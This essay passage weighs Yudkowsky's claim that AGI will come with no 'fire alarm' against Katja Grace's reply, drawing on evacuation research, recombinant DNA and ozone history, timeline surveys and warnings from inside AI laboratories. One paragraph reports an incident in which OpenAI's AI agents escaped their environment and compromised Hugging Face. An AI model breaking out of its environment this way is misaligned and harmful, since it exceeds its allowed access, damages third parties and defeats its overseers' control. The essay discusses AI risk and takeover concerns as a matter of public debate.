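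None of this evidence is strong by itself. Grace found the tweets by looking for people who ignored alarms, and a commenter pointed out that some of those alarms may have been drills. The same commenter had searched for how often people ignore alarms when they are with others, and found no replications of the 1968 experiment. The researcher behind the rerun never wrote it up. Grace isn't sure that the diners' reluctance explains the Woolworths deaths.

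Evacuation research supports her, though. Ignoring alarms is a familiar enough problem that Guylène Proulx (2000) of Canada's National Research Council wrote a bulletin called *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms*. Khan (2021), in *Human Response During Fire Events*, lists the reasons researchers give for delay: people deny that anything is wrong, assume the alarm is a test or a drill, or take their cue from others. Yudkowsky finds it puzzling that people obey fire alarms when so many are false, but for many people the false alarms are a reason to ignore them.

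People may not know what a fire alarm's sound means. An international standard specifies a three-pulse signal for telling everyone to leave a building immediately. *Study Shows Low Public Recognition of the Temporal-Three Evacuation Signal* (Proulx, 2001) found that few people recognised it. The signal was still fairly new in Canadian buildings, and older bells may do better, but an alarm can't create common knowledge of a fire if most people don't recognise it.

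### Why people leave when they do leave

Plenty of people do walk out when an alarm rings, and Grace doubts that common knowledge is the reason. If alarms rarely mean fire, an alarm can't make it common knowledge that there is a fire. It might make it common knowledge that one *ought* to leave, but anyone who has seen people ignore an alarm can't be sure that the others take it that way. This seems too strict. Someone wondering whether to stand up doesn't need certainty about what everyone else thinks, only decent odds of not looking odd. Still, she has several other explanations to offer:

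- An alarm is impersonal evidence. If you smell smoke and get up, your friends may doubt your nose, but you can point to an alarm. Her example for AI was that "have you seen GPT-3 though?" goes down better than "AI seems scary to me".
- Authority. In a school or a dormitory, staying put means a row with the university police or the fire brigade. In the second video, people who had sat through the alarm moved quickly when someone in a warden's vest told them to.
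- Leaving may simply be the norm, the thing a cooperative person does.
- A person may have committed to it beforehand, by saying that the smoke is probably nothing but that he'll go if the alarm rings.
- The noise is horrible, so even people with no fear of fire want to get away from it.
- Alarms wake sleepers and warn people in other parts of the building. Grace guesses that this is a large part of how they help, though she admits to recalling data in which most people who die in fires were awake.

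Several of these are closer to Yudkowsky's view than Grace allows. An order, a house rule and an unbearable noise all let people leave without seeming afraid, which is what he thinks a fire alarm does. But somebody has to arrange them in advance. One early reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that schools drill children to respond to alarms, probably because some children once didn't. People would not have been drilled to respond to a milestone in AI research.

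If a fire alarm's main function is to wake sleepers, the people who most need one for AI would be the officials and members of the public who haven't noticed any warning signs, because they lack information. Researchers who have been watching those signs for years would need something else.

### Caution without a signal

Grace thinks societies often become careful without any decisive moment. She mentions the ozone layer, recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), climate change and Covid.

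Recombinant DNA fits her description well. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 scientists at a conference voted to send a public letter of concern. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published another, asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed, over the objections of some attendees, to replace the pause with safety rules. US government guidelines followed in 1976, although nobody had fallen ill and no experiment had gone wrong.

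However, the 1974 letter looks a lot like an alarm, because it was public, listed the experiments to stop, and came from people the field respected. A few scientists created it themselves because no natural event had served as an alarm. Their audience was also easy to persuade, since it was a small academic field with little money yet at stake. And because the feared epidemics never came, we can't tell from this case whether this kind of gradual concern is well calibrated or just cautious.

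The ozone case is more mixed. Two chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans could destroy ozone. Grace points to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences as the nearest thing to an alarm, and the United States banned most such sprays in 1978. But the worldwide treaty, the Montreal Protocol, dates from 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Talks had begun before the hole was known, so its discovery can't fully explain the treaty, though it probably contributed.

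The strongest comment on Grace's post is from a reader who agrees that most risks come without alarms but thinks that is the problem. If gradual concern works so well, the commenter asks, why did Covid get so bad, Challenger explode and Chernobyl melt down, and why is the planet still warming?

Challenger is a poor example of people needing an alarm before they act, because engineers had argued against the launch the night before and managers overruled them. Covid is a better example, because gradual concern led to action too slowly, but an alarm didn't fix that. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, which is about as formal an alarm as exists, and many governments still waited until March to do much.

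### How concern spreads

Grace's own model starts with small talk. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes and wonders if it's smoke, and a third frowns and goes to look. At each step people show slightly more worry and see how the others react, until the group either acts or relaxes. This fits Khan's review, which says that the first thing people most often report doing in a fire is telling others.

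People's reactions to each other can also reduce the concern a group shows. Grace was once standing in a square abroad with colleagues when they heard an enormous bang. They joked about bombs, which led to more jokes, and then the subject changed, but she kept worrying and quietly looked it up on her phone.

The first person to act openly matters a great deal in this model, because each departure makes the next one less embarrassing. In Kinateder and Warren's real laboratory, a companion who walked out raised the share who left from 68% to 92%. Grace expects those who have left to become a group with its own loyalties, so that joining them is another way of conforming. That helps explain why many people voice their fears loudly. But group loyalties can also make it harder for everyone else to join, as when concern about climate change and Covid became a sign of political allegiance.

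In a simple threshold model, of the kind the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, a small change in one person can keep most of a group from acting. Suppose ten people smell smoke. One will leave unprompted, one will leave after somebody else has, one after two others have, and so on up to a person who waits for nine. All ten get out. If the second person is slightly more self-conscious and waits for two others instead of one, the first person leaves and nobody follows, although the group is almost as worried as before. If something then makes everyone need one fewer person ahead of them, all ten get out again.

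So Grace is right that a weak, partial push can be enough to make a group act, even without universal agreement. But Yudkowsky could also be right that a group will fail to act indefinitely while most of its members are nearly ready to.

By the end of her essay Grace doubts that fear is the issue. She finds it just as hard to wear a cape in public, to dance when nobody else is dancing, or to leave a sensible gap in an airport queue. She borrows a friend's word, "groupstruck", for people held back by the presence of others. Walking out may amount to asking the group to follow you, which is painful if nobody does. One test would be to announce "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person" on the way to the door. This should make leaving harder if people fear looking scared, and easier if they fear seeming to claim the lead. Grace thinks it would be easier, but nobody seems to have tried it in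 an experiment. She also points out that the groups in the smoke room were right, because there was no fire.

### Building one

Somebody chose how much smoke should set off a fire alarm, and somebody else decided what people should do when they heard it. A working alarm has a written plan behind it. In *Evacuation*, Proulx and Richardson say a building's designers and managers should draw up this fire safety plan with the fire department before anyone moves in, give every tenant a copy, and post parts of it on the walls.

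Grace concludes that people who think AI lacks a fire alarm should try to make one. She wants measurable benchmarks chosen early, and she wants respected institutions to agree in advance on what they mean and who must do what when a system reaches them. The people who write such a rule then don't have to look frightened when a benchmark is reached. A company could also appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the authority to halt a project. She thinks Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI were closer to an alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because a famous person had taken responsibility for the judgement.

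Such a trigger would address part of Yudkowsky's social claim, but building codes and drills grew out of a long history of fires, and there are no past cases of AGI to calibrate an alarm against. A commenter on Grace's post observes that nearly everyone has been burned or seen a building on fire, so a fire alarm reminds them of a danger they know, but most people have no comparable experience of AGI.

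Grace's best point is that someone who has looked at the evidence and thinks AGI is no concern shouldn't start panicking just because no alarm will ring. They should keep following the evidence and correct for the bias towards staying calm. This is better advice than telling people to choose between acting now and waiting forever, though Yudkowsky's alien parable gives a reason to start early that doesn't depend on alarms.

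Her model doesn't explain much about how quickly people act. Government guidelines came five years after Pollack's phone call, in a small field with few people to persuade, and the ozone treaty came thirteen years after the first warning. If Yudkowsky is right that confident forecasts of AGI become possible only a year or two ahead, people would have to do most of this slow work while the evidence is weak, which is when embarrassment does the most damage. Grace doesn't really disagree. She writes in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people, and that everyone will agree to act later than she would like, "and I suspect too late".

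## Has anything since 2017 served as the alarm?

By Yudkowsky's wording, a fire alarm must come before a running AGI, be unmistakable, become common knowledge, and let people act without worrying that they are acting too early. If these conditions had to hold for literally everyone, almost no sign could meet them, and even ordinary fire alarms would fail, since people often ignore them. A more useful question is how close each candidate came to meeting the conditions, and whether it fell short as a forecast or as permission to act.

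### Canaries

In early 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to name the signs in advance. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critic's reply on LessWrong, reprints his article in full. He chose four:

- an AI that formulates its own learning problems, which means deciding what to learn and then collecting and labelling the data
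- cars that drive themselves as well as people drive
- an AI doctor that can interview patients, consult colleagues and handle complications, as well as reading scans
- an assistant like Alexa that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni's conversation canary has fallen. He had tried a version of the trophy-and-suitcase schema on Alexa, which couldn't answer it, but any current chatbot can. In an October 2020 interview, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, he said the canaries hadn't fallen yet and that he would begin a proper Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on reading and writing and 700 on mathematics.

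It is harder to tell whether the other canaries have collapsed. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only in areas it has prepared for. Chatbots answer medical questions well, but human doctors still run the clinics. Etzioni found the learning-problem canary the most interesting, and AI seems to be approaching that milestone. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A sceptic can still reply that interns work on problems that somebody else sets.

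Etzioni had promised that after a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic agreed that most of the canaries would be real signs, but thought they would leave little time. He compared waiting for them to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic had started to spread. Another problem since then is that the canaries weakened over several years, so there was never a single day when people could agree that it was time to act.

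In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more careful way to choose such signs. Experts from several fields list what current systems can't do, and overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A allows progress on B. A canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, or one that lies on the only route to something important.

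Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on human-level AI, using interviews with 25 experts, and got three candidate canaries: flexible memory, the ability to split what a system perceives into separate concepts that it can recombine, and the ability to reason about things nobody can see, such as numbers or intentions. They drew the map's arrows themselves and call the map far from definitive. They also concede that some canaries might leave very little time before rapid progress. The method could help researchers decide where to look, but its results would make a poor alarm because nobody could name the day on which a language model acquired, for example, flexible memory.

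### From GPT-3 to the extinction statement

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, impressed many people in the field. Etzioni reacted as Yudkowsky had led readers to expect. He said that GPT-3 didn't understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does, and that he had watched the same excitement over one method after another for thirty years. This view was reasonable at the time, so GPT-3 couldn't work as an alarm.

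ChatGPT reached far more people after its release in November 2022. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% that December to 52% the following summer, and it was still 50% in 2025. Millions of people tried the chatbot and knew that millions of others had, so it became common knowledge that computers could now talk, but what this implied about AGI was still open. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was already an AGI or the impression was wrong.

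GPT-4 followed in March 2023. An open letter soon called for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems, and Bengio and Russell signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in Time magazine that month that many AI researchers expected a catastrophe, and that more of them would admit it in private than in public. He also recalled an idea from decades earlier, that people ought to stop and think before further using an AI that spoke fluently, called itself self-aware and demanded rights. Chatbots had already met that description, but he agreed that they were probably just imitating human talk, so even a sign people had thought of in advance was easy to explain away when it came.

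Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published one sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its page, *Statement on AI Risk*, says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, adds the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. Two signatories, Bengio and Hassabis, had sat on the 2017 panel that Yudkowsky questioned.

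The statement is probably the best counterexample to the social claim up to that point, because it made the fear respectable. But it gave no date and called for no specific action. Someone who expected AGI in 2090 could have signed it, and several of those who did sign intended to keep building AGI.

### Have the dates become clearer?

Yudkowsky predicted that after each breakthrough, people still wouldn't know how many more were needed, so timelines would stay about as unclear as in 2017. He allowed that people might be able to say timelines were getting shorter.

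Yudkowsky's evidence of murkiness was a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Some of them estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and on average gave even odds within 44 years. The rest estimated when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, and their answer was 121 years. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the second date shouldn't be later, but it was 77 years later. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had no real model and were saying what sounded proper.

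A reader suggested a more mundane explanation, the order of the questions. Respondents in the occupations group first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, then did the same for a job they expected to be automated especially late, and only then for all jobs. Anyone who wants to be consistent will give a later date each time. The reader still thought the result showed that respondents hadn't considered the question for even five minutes, which seems fair.

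Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016, first published in 2014), gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The later figures for researchers come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The newest figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table converts the 2016 answers to calendar years.

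| Survey | Machines can do every task, or a similar definition | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, published 2014 | 2040–2050 | – |
| AI researchers, 2016 | about 2060 | about 2137 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | – |

The every-task date didn't move between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came 13 years closer in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT appeared. The change of wording still made a difference of 69 years in 2023. The 2026 review attributes this to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the 2016 wording required only that somebody could build the machines.

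For the 2026 figure, the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists forecast the year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They defined AGI as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The experts gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does. The overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% around 2057. On these numbers, a typical expert in 2026 expected AGI no sooner than a typical respondent had twelve years earlier, although the people and the definitions differ.

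The investor Nathan Benaich is far more confident. His *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich gives no definition, so it's unclear how anyone will judge the prediction. By Benaich's own count, two of his ten predictions for the previous year came true, five partly did and three failed. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a forecast for superintelligence that was very close to "Could be tomorrow, could be decades". His range ran from 2027 to 2195, with a 10% chance that it arrives before then and a 10% chance that it arrives after.

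So the dates have mostly come closer without becoming much more precise, which is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted. People are better at forecasting the next year or so. Participants in a public survey about 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But even over short periods, progress tends to be faster than experts expect. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

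In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. This fits Yudkowsky's argument about peak knowledge well. The people closest to the work had the best idea of what was coming, but they had products to sell, so outsiders had a good reason not to believe them.

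### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

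A warning shot followed in August, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment they were meant to stay in and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its development work. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had suggested that an accident, an "AI Chernobyl", might serve as the alarm, but this one did too little harm to do so.

Then, within a week in early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone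 within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of human extinction was at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

The warnings continued through the autumn. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. By then even the defence press was reporting, in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive the next year.

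The present doesn't look much like the last years before AGI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2017. He expected sceptics to point out, almost to the end, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation, and heads of big research groups to write articles calling it foolish to worry that AI might destroy everything. Instead, some of the most senior people in the field have been writing that they are afraid of what they are building. He did call his scenario made up and implausibly specific, and he allowed that the signs might become blatant "very soon before the end". If AGI arrives in 2027, then 2026 fits that exception, but if it arrives in 2050, he was wrong about how long respected people would stay silent about the danger.

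### Why hasn't everybody left the building?

The warnings have not produced agreement. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, existential risk was not the main answer when a University College London team asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. These results can both be true, since someone may worry most about misinformation and still favour slowing development.

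The public is worried too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would be about relatively trivial dangers, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film. Concern about human control isn't trivial, so he was too pessimistic there. But people can worry about AI without paying much attention to it, and the forecasters who predicted 2025 benchmark results well overestimated how much AI would matter to the public that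 year.

Governments remain divided. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, summarizes the argument against early rules as being that they would sacrifice large economic gains and give ground to China. The companies' conduct is mixed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, weeks after shelving the previous version.

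Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain any of this. Pachocki and Hubinger express their fear openly, and a person who says in public that his work could kill everyone hardly needs an alarm to make fear acceptable. *Pacing the Frontier* gives a different reason for carrying on, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An alarm can't remove that pressure by itself. A person who leaves a burning building is safer even if nobody follows, but a laboratory that stops alone may only lose its place to a rival.

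People who share the fear also disagree about the remedy. The employees want tools for slowing down later. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Yudkowsky's alarm was supposed to make it common knowledge that a particular policy was now right, and so far no policy is commonly known to be right.

### What if AGI comes gradually, or is already here?

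Some critics think Yudkowsky's argument depends on AGI arriving suddenly. If AI went from unimpressive to overwhelming in weeks, there would be few signs beforehand. But one LessWrong commenter argued that if AI spends years writing people's code, beating students at Olympiad mathematics and disrupting elections, public opinion will have time to change and will change politics too.

There is good evidence that progress has been gradual, at least in office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found broad, steady improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the AI success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The polls also suggest the commenter was right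 about public opinion.

The objection is stronger against the social claim than against the forecasting one. For forecasting, not knowing how many steps are left is just as much of a problem when the steps are small. Gradual progress also gives people no obvious moment to act together, and they may get used to it, like a group that smells slightly more smoke every month. Still, gradual progress is much better than the Hiroshima-style surprise that Yudkowsky also thought possible.

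AGI may also have already arrived, which would make any new alarm too late. In September 2026 OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spoke openly of its arrival. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than the full range of intellectual work. If they are right, the forecasting claim held up extremely well, because only a few months earlier the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had said 2050. Only alarms from before September could then count, and none of them met all four conditions.

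It would also mean that Yudkowsky was too optimistic in implying that a running AGI would at least settle the matter. He wrote that there would be no fire alarm "that is not an actual running AGI". Some of the people who built GPT-6 Astra think it may be an AGI, while others in the field are still arguing about the definition.
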